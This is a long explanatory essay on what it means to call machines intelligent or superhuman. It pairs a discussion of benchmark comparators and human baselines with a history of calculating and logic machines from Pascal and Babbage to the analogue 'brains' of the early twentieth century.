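# Calling machines intelligent and superhuman, from the arithmetic machine to the AI models of 2026

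## What the words "intelligent" and "superhuman" claim about a machine

People have compared calculating machines with the human mind since the seventeenth century, but calling machines intelligent became common only with the electronic computers of the 1940s and 1950s. More recently, people have called some machines superhuman. Both words suggest a measurement, but neither has an agreed unit. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) build machines to do work that takes thought when a person does it, but they have never agreed on a definition of their field. *Defining AI (Annotated)* (2021), from AI100, a long-running Stanford University study, suggests that this vagueness has probably helped the field grow.

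A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, since it works far faster than a human brain and almost never makes a mistake, but few people would call it intelligent. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is* (2026) found that when Americans think of AI, the technology that most often comes to mind first is the chatbot, a program that converses in ordinary language. The AI100 panel asked, "Is a calculator intelligent?", and gave a qualified yes. It treated intelligence as a spectrum with many dimensions, which also includes thermostats and animal brains. On this view, a calculator differs from a brain in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, but not in kind. The panel also acknowledged that a device as simple as a calculator bears little resemblance to today's AI.

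That answer is easier to accept if we separate how well a machine performs a task from how it does so and how wide a range of tasks it can perform. "Superhuman" mostly describes how well a machine performs, while "intelligent" usually covers its method and range. So a person who calls the calculator superhuman at arithmetic may not disagree with a person who denies that it thinks.

### Narrow and general systems

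A narrow system performs one task or a small family of tasks. A car's satnav, for example, can find a route across a strange city faster than most drivers could with a map, but it can do almost nothing else. A general system can do a wide and open-ended range of tasks, including some that its makers did not build it for. A chatbot can suggest a route, translate road signs and draft a letter contesting a parking fine. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) similarly describes general-purpose AI as systems that can write, code, translate or generate images.

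A narrow system can be superhuman. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give two examples from their own laboratory, Google DeepMind: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Because each is superhuman in only one domain, they do not call either a superintelligence, a term they use informally for a system that outperforms even large groups of human experts at virtually every task.

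Breadth is hard to measure because someone has to choose the tasks. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, a high score shows no more breadth than the tested tasks have, and whoever makes the claim usually chooses those tasks. A company could test its product on forty tasks that are all kinds of office writing. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes abandoning lists because the possible skills are effectively unlimited and nobody can test them all. It would instead judge a system by how quickly it adapts to a new task. This removes the need for an exhaustive list, but a tester still has to choose which new tasks to try.

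### Performance and process

Two pupils can both get full marks on the times tables up to 12 × 12 when one has memorised the 144 answers and the other has learned how to multiply. A question outside the tables, such as 13 × 17, will show the difference.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) builds an argument on the same contrast, using the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers written Chinese questions by following a rulebook. A questioner can ask the room to multiply any two numbers. There are infinitely many such questions, so no finite rulebook can list all the answers, and its arithmetic part must contain a method for multiplying. The proof requires infinitely many questions. A real questioner has limited time, so a large enough table could answer every question short enough to ask. That table would be absurdly large, since covering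 just the pairs of eight-digit numbers would take about eight thousand trillion entries.

A calculator has a method, so by this test it is like the pupil who can multiply. Anyone who denies that it is intelligent has to argue that it is too narrow, or that thinking involves something more than having a method.

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) sorts definitions of AI by whether they concern behaviour or thinking, and by whether the standard is human or ideal. The scheme comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook. A machine that meets the human-behaviour standard may do what a person does "for different reasons", for instance by following hard-wired rules. Krafft and colleagues place the Alan Turing Institute's definition in this group. It covers making computers do things that require intelligence when humans do them. Read literally,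 that definition includes calculators. AI researchers have mostly aimed for the ideal standard, under which resemblance to people does not matter. An earlier analysis by Latanya Sweeney put 987 of 996 works cited in the textbook under that standard.

How a machine reaches its results matters in practice, because it affects whether good results will carry over to new cases. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, describes a system that was very successful at identifying skin cancers in photographs. An important cue was a ruler in the picture, since photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. The cue would be useless in a clinic that put rulers in every photograph or in none.

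People can also underestimate a machine. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* borrows from cognitive science the distinction between what a system does on one occasion and what it can do. As *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* explains, the way a tester gives a task to people and to machines can distort the result, so a machine may fail because of the set-up rather than a lack of ability.

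A person's performance on one task is often a fair guide to their performance on others. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that the American bar exam is a valid test for humans because those who pass tend to have the other abilities a lawyer needs, but that nobody had shown this to be true of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that did well on the exam. The calculator is an extreme case, because its ability to multiply eight-digit numbers is evidence only that it can do arithmetic. A person who could do this in their head would probably also have an unusually good memory and concentration, which would help with other tasks.

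Such judgements also change over time. The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Krafft and colleagues quote John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, describing it: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."

### "Superhuman" before machines

Merriam-Webster's *superhuman* entry dates the word's first known use to 1599, in the sense of divine or above the human. Oxford University Press' *Super takes off* (2021) cites a phrase from the same year about women's "super humane and angelicall natures", a complimentary metaphor. The dictionary's other sense is milder and means beyond normal human power, size or capability, as in the superhuman efforts people make. So before anyone applied the word to a computer, it could mean above every human or only above the ordinary human, and speakers rarely had to say which they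 meant.

### What a superhuman claim must specify

The difference matters with machines, and it isn't the only thing the word "superhuman" leaves unspecified. Anyone who calls a machine superhuman has to specify which humans it beats, at which task and under what conditions, by which measure, and whether those people had the same tools as the machine.

The comparator is the person, group or score that a machine is measured against. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* calls superhuman performance "a vague term" and lists four possible comparators: the average person, the average expert, the best human, and humanity's entire collective ability. A pocket calculator beats at least the first three at arithmetic, which is one reason it is such a clear example. Many newer claims rest on a human baseline, a measured human score on a test, which may not show who the people were. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues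 (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, contrast chess, where IBM's computer Deep Blue faced the champion Garry Kasparov, with tests of language understanding, where the humans were often people paid per task online. On one such test the workers earned about $3.60 an hour, and it is difficult to know how much effort they made.

The choice of tasks can decide whether people or machines do better on a test. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote elementary questions that leading AI models still make mistakes on, and had four people attempt each one. People did best on questions about pictures and worst on mathematical ones, while the models showed the reverse order. They warn that the accuracy figures for people and models are not directly comparable, because the question sets differed, but the ordering is enough to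 show that adding picture questions will favour people and adding mathematical ones will favour machines. Selecting questions also raised the human score, from 80.3% on the 315 candidates to 90.8% on the 136 left after a filter removed ambiguous questions and any that more than one of the four people had missed.

The conditions under which a machine outperforms people include the time allowed. In *PaperBench* (2025), people and AI systems tried to reproduce published AI research. The model o1, which OpenAI released in 2024, was ahead in the early hours, but the people overtook it after 24 hours. A newer model might well stay ahead for longer, but a report of the result would still need to state how long the test ran, and few reports do. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for AI models that interpret images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those 49 stated a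 time limit for the people.

A model's average accuracy can be very different from its worst-case accuracy. The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* answer 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The paper also groups the questions into families of four close variants and measures how often a model answers every variant correctly four times in a row, which takes sixteen correct answers. On this measure, the same five models average 85.8%, and the leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 92.4%. If Astra's errors were random, then with a single-try accuracy of 97.8% it would answer all sixteen correctly only about 70% of the time, so its mistakes must cluster on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Each person answered only the original version of a question, and only once, so there is no human score to compare with these, and the test cannot show whether any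 model is superhuman by this measure.

Speed and cost are measures too, and a machine can win on both while losing on accuracy.

Studies vary widely in which tools they let human participants use. Kelly and colleagues allowed pen and paper or a plain scratchpad and barred calculators, web search and AI assistants, because the models also worked without outside tools. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build software agents, let its two human participants use an AI coding assistant, so its human baseline is a score for a person and an AI together. The AI system under test scored below the better of the two human attempts on most tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, some of the human experts had AI tools, and METR warns that this may have raised their scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting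 standard, would require anyone who publishes a human baseline to state at least how long the people had and what resources they could use.

Either rule can be reasonable. A comparison without tools measures ability, and one with tools is closer to what an employer would want to know. But the two rules can give very different results. A calculator is superior to an unaided person at arithmetic, but its only advantage over a person with another calculator is the time that person takes to press the keys. Genewein and colleagues note that the human threshold keeps rising as technology improves what people can do. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and using it. To rule this out, Genewein and colleagues allow the humans in their definition only the technology of 2010.

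### An invented example

Imagine a machine that reads handwritten addresses on parcels and checks its readings against a stored list of every street in the country. Its makers test it on 1,000 labels, 900 clean and 100 smudged, and it reads 970 correctly. They also test some office workers and some trained postal clerks, at first without the list.

| Comparator | Task and conditions | Human result | Machine result | Superhuman? |
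|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average office worker | All 1,000 labels, no street list | 950 correct | 970 correct | Yes |
| Average office worker | All 1,000 labels, with the street list | 980 correct | 970 correct | No |
| Average trained clerk | All 1,000 labels, no street list | 985 correct | 970 correct | No |
| Average trained clerk | The 900 clean labels, no street list | 893 correct | 898 correct | Yes |
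| Average trained clerk | The 100 smudged labels, no street list | 92 correct | 72 correct | No |
| Average trained clerk | Time to read all 1,000 labels | 3 hours | 2 minutes | Yes |

Every row describes the same machine on the same day. An advertisement could quote the top row and a clerks' union could quote the third, and both would be accurate. A postal service deciding whether to buy the machine would probably care most about its speed and its performance on smudged labels, and might let it read everything and send the doubtful labels to a clerk.

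## Arithmetic machines from Pascal to Babbage, and how calculation lost its standing as intelligence

### Pascal, Hobbes and Leibniz

In 1642 Blaise Pascal, then a teenager, began work on a machine to help his father, a French tax official, add long columns of numbers. The machine was a brass box with a row of spoked wheels on its lid, one for each digit. To add a number, the user put a stylus between the spokes and turned each wheel by the right number of steps, like dialling an old telephone. The running total appeared in a row of small windows.

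The hard part of Pascal's design was carrying. To add 285 to 437, the user first turns the units wheel five steps, from 7 past 9 to 2. As the wheel passes from 9 to 0, the tens wheel has to move forward by one. Pascal gave each wheel a weighted arm, which the wheel raises gradually as it turns towards 9. When the wheel passes to 0, the arm falls and pushes the next wheel forward one step. The falling weights supply the force, so a carry can run through the whole machine. If each wheel had pushed the next one directly, adding 1 to 999,999 would have required one finger to turn every wheel at once, and the machine would probably have jammed.

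Pascal's machine did not sell well. The historian of science Lorraine Daston told Jack Gross, in *An interview with Lorraine Daston*, that Pascal advised users to check its results by hand, which undermined its purpose.

In the *Pensées* (1670, in a 2020 translation), a collection of notes that friends published after his death, Pascal judged the arithmetic machine on two scales, thought and will. He wrote that its effects come nearer to thought than anything animals do, but that, unlike animals, it does nothing to suggest it has a will.

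Thomas Hobbes linked arithmetic much more closely to thought. In *Leviathan* (1651) he defined reason as reckoning, meaning adding and subtracting the consequences of the names we give to things. A few years later, in *De Corpore*, he gave the example of someone who sees a thing far off and knows only that it is a body. Closer up, the observer sees it move and concludes that it is alive, then hears it speak and concludes that it is rational. Adding the ideas of body, life and rationality gives the idea of a human being. If all reasoning works like this, a machine that adds is doing a small part of what a mind does.

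Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who designed a machine that could add, multiply and divide, hoped for a symbolic language in which people could settle disputes by calculating. He also complained in 1685 that it was unworthy of excellent people to lose hours like slaves over calculations that anyone could do with a machine. The two views are compatible because Leibniz wanted to hand over only the labour of following the language's rules, not the work of devising them, which would take great ability.

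### Prony's logarithm tables

A century later the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised a project along exactly those lines. *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (Daston, 2017) tells its history. The project began in 1791, during the French Revolution, as a monument to the new metric system, and aimed to calculate some 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places. Logarithms let people replace multiplication with addition. To multiply two numbers, they looked up the logarithm of each, added the two, and looked up which number had that total as its logarithm.

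Prony had read Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, where each worker does one small step, and decided to "manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins". He divided the work among three groups. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the general formulas. Seven or eight people trained in algebra turned the formulas into numbers and instructions. Seventy or eighty workers, who needed only elementary arithmetic, then did millions of additions and subtractions and wrote the results by hand into seventeen folio volumes.

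The scheme depended on the method of differences, which reduces a long table to repeated addition. Square numbers show how it works:

| Number | Square | Difference from the previous square | Change in that difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 2 |

The last column never changes. To find the square of 6, a worker adds 2 to 9 to get 11, then adds 11 to 25 to get 36, without multiplying or knowing what a square is. Logarithms don't follow this kind of pattern exactly, but over a short stretch of the table a formula of the same kind comes close enough. The algebraists supplied the starting values for each stretch, and the workers filled in the rest. The workers did about 1,000 additions or subtractions a day, all in duplicate to expose errors.

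Prony called these methods "purely mechanical", although everyone on the project calculated by hand with quill pens. Daston explains the word by the people who did the work. Prony reported that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers with the most limited intelligence, who led, in his words, an almost automatic existence. This is weak evidence, because it was only his impression of his staff, published in 1824, some thirty years after the project began. Even if he was right, it shows only that people can add accurately without understanding what the sums are for. They may still have had to concentrate hard.

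The word "mechanical" was also an old insult. In the interview with Gross, Daston traces it to the Middle Ages, when universities taught the liberal arts and looked down on the mechanical arts, such as farming and cooking. Shakespeare's contemporaries applied the word to people who did such work, which is why the artisans in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* are "rude mechanicals". Arithmetic had been one of the liberal arts, although the university subject dealt more with the properties of numbers than with doing sums. By the late eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician who wrote textbooks for the new French schools, advised against learning multiplication tables by rote because that would be merely mechanical.

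### From Prony's workers to the Difference Engine

The English mathematician Charles Babbage was finding errors in almost everyone's printed tables when he thought of a machine that would both calculate and print the figures, preventing mistakes in arithmetic and copying (Green, 2001, *Charles Babbage, the Analytical Engine, and the Possibility of a 19th-Century Cognitive Science*). Doron Swade's *Automatic Computation* reports that Dionysius Lardner, who campaigned for Babbage's engines, publicised a survey of forty volumes of tables whose publishers had already acknowledged more than 3,700 errors.

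Prony's project gave Babbage an argument that such a machine was possible. The method of differences reduces the calculation of a table to additions, and people who knew little else had done those additions reliably. Babbage reasoned that a machine could do the additions if they required no understanding. In an 1822 letter to Humphry Davy, the president of the Royal Society, he proposed replacing Prony's lowest tier with machinery, so that people would only have to copy down the figures. Ten years later, in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, he wrote that this tier's work "may almost be termed mechanical" and offered it as proof that the division of labour applies to mental work too.

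The argument was sound, but it did not show that anyone could build the machine. Babbage's Difference Engine was designed to hold each difference on its own column of toothed wheels and add each column to the next, as the workers had done on paper. The government had paid more than £17,000 towards the engine by 1833, when it suspended the project with only a small part working.

Even so, contemporaries described the engine in terms nobody had used for Prony's workers. Henry Colebrooke, presenting Babbage with the Astronomical Society's gold medal, praised the engine for substituting "mechanical performance for an intellectual process". The astronomer Francis Baily was more interested in how it would free people from thousands of tedious additions. Lady Byron saw the working portion at Babbage's house in 1833 and called it a "thinking machine", adding "for so it seems".

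She had watched one of Babbage's favourite demonstrations. The engine counted up to 10,000 in ones and then, without anyone touching it, went on to 10,002, 10,005 and 10,009, with the gap growing by one each time. Babbage had set up the change beforehand. As Seth Bullock explains in *Charles Babbage and the Emergence of Automated Reason*, he wanted to show that an apparent miracle might follow from a law that God had laid down at the start. But the trick also made the machine look as if it had changed its mind. One visitor, whom Schaffer (2007) quotes in *OK Computer*, thought such behaviour seemed incomprehensible "without the exercise of volition and thought", whereas Pascal had found volition missing from the arithmetic machine.

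### "The engine knows"

By then Babbage was designing a more ambitious machine, the Analytical Engine, which he never completed. It would have taken its instructions from punched cards, like those that controlled patterns on a Jacquard loom. It could have repeated a set of cards, and its results so far could have determined which cards it followed next. It was meant to calculate any function, whereas the Difference Engine could tabulate only functions that suited the method of differences.

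Babbage found it hard to describe these machines without using words for mental activity. In a footnote to an 1837 paper, he explained that the analogy with the mind had "almost forced upon me the figurative employment of the same terms", and that the terms were convenient and saved long explanations. He used "the engine knows" to mean that one of several possible results had occurred, and that the parts had moved in a way that forced a particular next step.

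Babbage also used the words memory and foresight for mechanisms he designed to carry digits, which Pascal's machine had done with falling weights. In the Difference Engine, a wheel passing from 9 to 0 pushed a lever aside, and the lever stayed there until later in the cycle, when an arm moved it back and added one to the next wheel. In *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher* (1864), Babbage saw a slight analogy to memory in this, because the lever kept a record of something still to be done. Carrying one digit after another was slow, so for the Analytical Engine he devised a way to detect every carry that was due, including those that would have to pass through a run of nines, and make them all at once. He called this teaching the engine to foresee.

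Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer who heard Babbage lecture in Turin, published an account of the Analytical Engine in 1842. He divided mathematics into a mechanical part and a part that requires reason, and he called the engine an automaton and "not a thinking being". According to Green, Menabrea came close to claiming that it could replace Prony's second tier, the people who put numbers into the formulas, as well as the third. That would have extended mechanical work to much more skilled tasks, although Menabrea still left the choice of formulas to mathematicians.

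Ada Lovelace, Lady Byron's daughter, translated Menabrea's article in 1843 and added long notes. In the best known of them, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Babbage had similarly written in 1841 that the engine "cannot invent" and must get its laws from human intellect. The counting trick fits this view well, because Babbage had planned the jump at 10,000 that surprised his guests.

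Lovelace thought the engine was more than a faster adding machine. She suggested that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between notes in suitable symbols. Green reads this as a point about algebra, whose operations can apply to things other than numbers, though people often take it as a claim that the engine would be creative. On Green's reading, the two passages are consistent, because a machine can follow musical rules that it did not invent.

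Elsewhere Lovelace's language was looser. Menabrea denied that the engine could proceed by trial and guesswork, but she added that it was capable, in some circumstances, of "feeling about" to discover which of several possibilities had occurred. She also warned that people tend to overrate a remarkable new thing at first and then undervalue it when it disappoints them. That undervaluing resembles the AI effect, but she attributed it to disappointment, whereas the AI effect can follow a complete success.

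Pascal and Lovelace both accepted that calculating machines got results, but Pascal said they lacked will and Lovelace said they lacked originality. Lovelace's test is more demanding because it also excludes a great deal of human work, including that of Prony's lowest tier of workers.

### How calculation lost its standing

Daston argues that between about 1800 and 1970 calculation fell from an intellectual activity to a mechanical one, even though people went on doing much of it. The spread of calculating machines made the people who calculated seem more like machines and disqualified calculation "as an intelligent activity", but it did not lead people to call the machines intelligent. This resembles the AI effect, except that the AI effect starts when a machine can do the task, whereas Prony and Babbage called calculation mechanical decades before any machine did it on a large scale. The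 French businessman Thomas de Colmar invented the Arithmometer, the first commercially successful calculating machine, in 1820, but only about 500 had sold by 1865, and it did not come into wide use until the 1870s.

Calculation lost its standing when different people came to do it, and doing it came to imply something different about a person. One objection is that it had never stood very high, since Leibniz thought it slavish in 1685 and John Flamsteed, England's first Astronomer Royal, called it harder labour than threshing. But both were complaining about work that they and other learned people had to do themselves.

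That change was slow and uneven. Half a century after Prony, calculating could still be the first step in a scientific career. In 1838, at seventeen, Edwin Dunkin started work at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich as a computer, which then meant a person who computes. On his first day he filled in printed forms on the position of Mercury from eight in the morning until eight at night. The work was poorly paid drudgery, but he later became president of the Royal Astronomical Society.

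At the British *Nautical Almanac*, which published astronomical tables for sailors, the superintendent could once tell one employee with a master's degree to "do the Moon Transit" and expect finished copy four or five months later. By the 1930s, after the office had brought in calculating machines, the same job took six or seven people working from perhaps 100 to 120 sets of instructions. Many of the new staff were young unmarried women, whom the office hired because their wages were low. The thinking had moved to the supervisors, and planning the work now made up 20% to 30% of the whole calculation. The new methods were still at least 20% cheaper overall.

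Operating the machines still took mental effort. A 1931 study of women who operated calculating machines for a French railway counted sixteen steps in each calculation and found that they had to concentrate the whole time. Psychologists of the period regarded the ability to keep one's attention on a dull task as the essence of an act of will. By that standard, the operators supplied the will that Pascal had said the machine lacked, but they got little credit for it. Their continued mental effort is the strongest evidence for Daston's view that the low standing of calculation came from how employers organised it and whom they hired.

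Simon Schaffer's article "Babbage's Intelligence" (1994) asks who gained the credit that the workers lost. As Bullock notes, Schaffer plays on two meanings of "intelligence": the ability to think, and useful information of the kind an army gathers. A factory that produced tables was manufacturing useful information, and its owner could claim the ability to think. Schaffer later argues in *OK Computer* that Babbage defined intelligence by the qualities of a good manager, especially foresight and close supervision, and then built those qualities into the engines.

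The people who made the engines had reason to object. Babbage's wheels needed extraordinary precision, and much of the skill belonged to the toolmaker Joseph Clement and his workshop. Babbage and Clement fell out badly, partly over who had the right to make more of the machines, which Babbage insisted were "the absolute creations of my own mind". Workers who visited exhibitions of machinery at the time complained that the displays hid their part in making it. In *Origin Stories*, Meredith Whittaker goes further than Schaffer and argues that Babbage's engines cannot be separated from his ideas on how to discipline workers.

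Green and Schaffer disagree about how seriously to take Babbage's mental vocabulary. Green concludes that Babbage never regarded the engines as intelligent and that he cared mainly about industry and economy. The 1837 footnote supports this, since Babbage says there that the terms are figurative. Schaffer quotes the same footnote but believes that Babbage thought the machines displayed intelligence in the manager's sense. Green has the better evidence about what Babbage believed. Schaffer's argument about credit still holds, because Babbage could take credit for the engine's work whether or not the engine was thinking.

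The seven or eight algebraists in the middle of Prony's pyramid also tended to miss out on credit. Daston thinks they deserve more attention than anyone else on the project, because they broke hard mathematics into steps simple enough for people, and later machines, to follow. She calls this analytical intelligence and sees it as a forerunner of computer programming. The superintendent of the *Nautical Almanac* was doing the same thing when writing those hundred-odd sets of instructions.

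### Calculating prodigies

Calculation had not lost all its standing, as the continued admiration for people who were extraordinarily good at it suggests. In the late nineteenth century, theatres put these "lightning calculators" on stage. The French Academy of Sciences appointed a commission, which included the mathematician Henri Poincaré, to examine two of them, Jacques Inaudi and Pericles Diamandi.

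The conclusion people drew from a talent for arithmetic did change. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, admirers of Leonhard Euler, Carl Friedrich Gauss and André-Marie Ampère told stories of their childhood feats of arithmetic as early signs of mathematical genius. By the end of the nineteenth century, Daston finds, psychologists and mathematicians were insisting that such cases were exceptions and that great calculators were hardly ever great mathematicians. Writers on calculating machines were especially fond of this point.

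The psychologist Alfred Binet, who later helped to create the first modern intelligence test, studied Inaudi and Diamandi in the laboratory and published his results in 1894. He also arranged a contest between one of the two prodigies and four cashiers from the Bon Marché department store in Paris, who added up prices in their heads all day. The best cashier beat the prodigy at multiplying by small numbers, but the prodigy beat all four on problems with more digits. Binet concluded that the prodigies' real gifts were memory and "force of attention", at least for numbers, and described such people as otherwise unremarkable or even backward, like children who had never aged.

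Binet's study fits Daston's thesis, since it separates admiration for the skill from any judgement about general intelligence. But it is weaker evidence that calculating skill and general intelligence are in fact separate. Binet tested only two people and relied on older accounts for the rest. He accounted for Gauss, an obvious difficulty, by saying that mathematicians of this kind lost their gift for calculation as their genius matured. But Alexander Aitken, a twentieth-century professor of mathematics at Edinburgh, kept his gift, and was one of the fastest mental calculators on record while also doing important work in algebra and statistics.

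## Machines called brains, from the logic piano to ENIAC, 1869 to 1950

### Jevons's logic piano

Prony and Babbage had treated arithmetic as mechanical work, but logic was harder to dismiss as mechanical, because drawing a conclusion from premises is a standard example of reasoning. In 1869 a clockmaker in Salford built the English economist and logician William Stanley Jevons a machine that did part of this reasoning. It looked like a miniature upright piano. The user typed the premises on a keyboard, and the machine displayed every combination of properties that the premises allowed.

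Barrett and Connell, in *Jevons and the Logic 'Piano'*, explain the method with a story that Jevons liked, from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus. A dog chasing an animal comes to a place where the path splits in three. It sniffs at two of the branches, finds no scent, and runs down the third without stopping to sniff. Jevons's machine also worked by elimination. Suppose the premises are that all iron is metal and that all metals are elements. A thing can be iron or not, metal or not, and an element or not, which gives eight combinations:

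| Iron? | Metal? | Element? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Stays |
| Yes | Yes | No | Conflicts with "all metals are elements" |
| Yes | No | Yes | Conflicts with "all iron is metal" |
| Yes | No | No | Conflicts with "all iron is metal" |
| No | Yes | Yes | Stays |
| No | Yes | No | Conflicts with "all metals are elements" |
| No | No | Yes | Stays |
| No | No | No | Stays |

To enter the first premise, the user typed an equation meaning "iron is the same as metallic iron". When the user pressed the full-stop key, the combinations that conflicted with the premise disappeared from the display. Four combinations remained after all the premises had been entered. Only one included iron, and in that one the thing was also an element, so all iron is an element.

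The machine could handle four terms, and so sixteen combinations. Each further term would have doubled the number of combinations, and Jevons gave up on a bigger version because it would have taken up a whole wall of his office. He still thought machinery could in theory rival "the most practiced mathematicians in all branches of their science", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *William Stanley Jevons as polymath* (2026).

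Later writers have praised the machine's speed. History of Information's *William Stanley Jevons Constructs the First Logic Machine to Solve Complicated Problems* calls it superhuman. *Logic Machines*, an encyclopedia article, calls the piano the first logic machine that could solve a complicated problem faster than a person could without one. The machine was probably faster on a problem with four terms and several premises, because someone working on paper might have to write out sixteen combinations and cross them off one by one, but it was probably slower on a syllogism as simple as the one about iron.

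### Peirce on what machines lack

In *Logical Machines* (1887), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce worked through a syllogism as Jevons's machine would handle it: all D is C, all C is B, so all D is B. The machine also has a fourth letter, A, which plays no part in the argument, so it ends by displaying eight combinations. The user then has to notice that every combination containing D also contains B. Peirce thought this was much harder than drawing the conclusion unaided. He also counted ten movements to work the syllogism on the machine. A neater design by the logician Allan Marquand needed only two presses of the keys, with a pull on a cord after each, but the user still had to pick the conclusion out of a list.

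Peirce wanted to know how much thinking a machine could do and how much people would have to do themselves. To mechanise the argument "if A then B, if B then C, therefore if A then C", a maker connects the machine's parts so that event A forces B and B forces C, which means that A also forces C. In a row of three cogs, for example, turning the first turns the third. Peirce thought that people reason in much the same way, by constructing an image in their heads according to certain rules and observing the result. On this account every machine is a reasoning machine, and so is a chemist's flask, because the laws of nature produce from its contents a result that the chemist did not put there.

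If a flask can reason, then it is little praise to say that a machine reasons. Peirce went on to describe two things that every machine lacks. The first is initiative, since a machine "cannot find its own problems" and cannot choose between different ways of solving them. His example was a theorem in geometry whose proof uses few premises and very simple reasoning but takes 70 or 80 steps. He doubted that anyone could make a machine that would find its own way through them, and thought that even a machine that did would be doing only what its makers had designed it to do. Lovelace had made a similar point about originality, but Peirce did not regard the lack of it as a defect, because people want a machine to do their business and not its own. He wrote that no builder wants an original workman and that no board of American college trustees would hire an original professor.

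Peirce also argued that a machine's range is limited, since one built for four letters cannot deal with a fifth. He admitted that the unaided mind is limited too, but argued that a mind with a pencil and plenty of paper is not. He did not ask what a machine could do with as much paper. In 1937 the British mathematician Alan Turing published a description of a hypothetical machine of that kind, which could carry out any task that could be written as a finite list of instructions. The general-purpose computers of the 1940s weakened Peirce's argument about range, but they did much less to answer his point about initiative.

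In an undated manuscript, *Reasoning and Instinct*, Peirce denied that logical machines strictly reason, because they cannot criticise their own work or correct faults in it. This is consistent with the 1887 article only if "reasoning" has two senses, one that means getting from premises to a conclusion and another that also includes checking that the conclusion follows.

### Brass brains and electric brains

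Newspapers and magazines applied words for thinking to machines more freely than Peirce did, often to machines that did no logic. Many of these were analogue machines, which represent a quantity by something physical that varies smoothly, such as a pulley's position or the strength of an electric current. A digital machine, like Pascal's, works with separate digits.

The US Coast and Geodetic Survey completed an analogue machine for predicting tides in 1910 and used it until 1965. Its nickname was Old Brass Brains, which NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, uses in its caption to a photograph from about 1939. The height of the tide depends on the motions and positions of the Earth, moon and sun, and mathematicians can describe it as the sum of many waves, each with its own rhythm. The machine combined 37 of these waves, according to NOAA's page *Tide Predicting Machine No. 2*. Gears moved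 a pulley up and down in time with each wave, a chain running over all the pulleys added their movements, and a pen drew the result.

By then the name had reached the public. Boing Boing's *Brass Brain was the equal of 100 mathematicians* (2008) reproduces a November 1928 account in which the "Brass Brain" could do the work of 100 trained mathematicians. NOAA now puts the figure at 125. Both figures measure the amount of work, since any one of those mathematicians could have predicted a tide given enough time. About 70% of the machine's predictions came within five minutes of the observed tide. Floods, earthquakes and strong winds caused some of the errors, and would have upset a mathematician's predictions just as badly.

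In 1927 the *New York Times* put a "Thinking Machine" on its front page. A group led by Vannevar Bush, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had invented it to solve equations about long-distance power lines. *Vannevar Bush and the Differential Analyzer* (Owens, 1986) describes how they did it. The slow part of solving the equations was multiplying two changing quantities and finding the area under the resulting curve. Bush's student Herbert Stewart realised that an ordinary electricity meter does this, because it multiplies voltage by current and keeps a running total. The group therefore represented the two quantities electrically, ran them through a meter and linked the meter to a pen, which drew the answer as a graph.

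Bush told reporters that the machine might be called "an adding machine carried to the extreme". The New Zealand newspaper *Press*, in *"Thinking" Machine* (1927), reported that it could solve problems too complex for the human brain. According to the same article, the machine took between eight minutes and a few hours to do calculations that would take an engineer between a month and a year, so an engineer could do at least some of them. The machine was superhuman in speed but probably not in accuracy, since a revised version was accurate only to within several per cent and a patient engineer could probably have done better.

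The press used similar names for other machines from MIT. In September 1931, *Popular Mechanics* ran the headline "Electric Brain Solves the Hardest Problems" above a notice about a calculator that turned mathematical problems into rays of light (JF Ptak Science Books, 2015). Bush's group meanwhile replaced the electricity meter with purely mechanical parts and called the new machine a differential analyser. The largest version weighed almost a hundred tons and calculated firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim, during the war. According to Owens, when MIT could finally announce it in 1945, the press hailed it as a great electromechanical brain.

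Power companies had their own analogue machine, the network analyser, a small-scale electrical model of a power grid. Engineers connected components to match the real lines, switched on the current and measured what happened. The historian Aristotle Tympas describes in *Perpetually Laborious* how these models grew from boards of components into an apparatus that filled a room by 1929.

Tympas also found an *Atlanta Journal* story from July 1948 about the network analyser at Georgia Tech, an engineering university in the city. Paint had been scarce during the war, and steel power lines in India had rusted and fallen. A power company there needed to send the same amount of electricity through the remaining lines, and took its problem to what the newspaper called America's "largest electromechanical brain". The story also called the analyser a "giant brain" and credited it, rather than the engineers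 who set up the model and read the meters, with having "thought out" similar problems from Florida to Pennsylvania.

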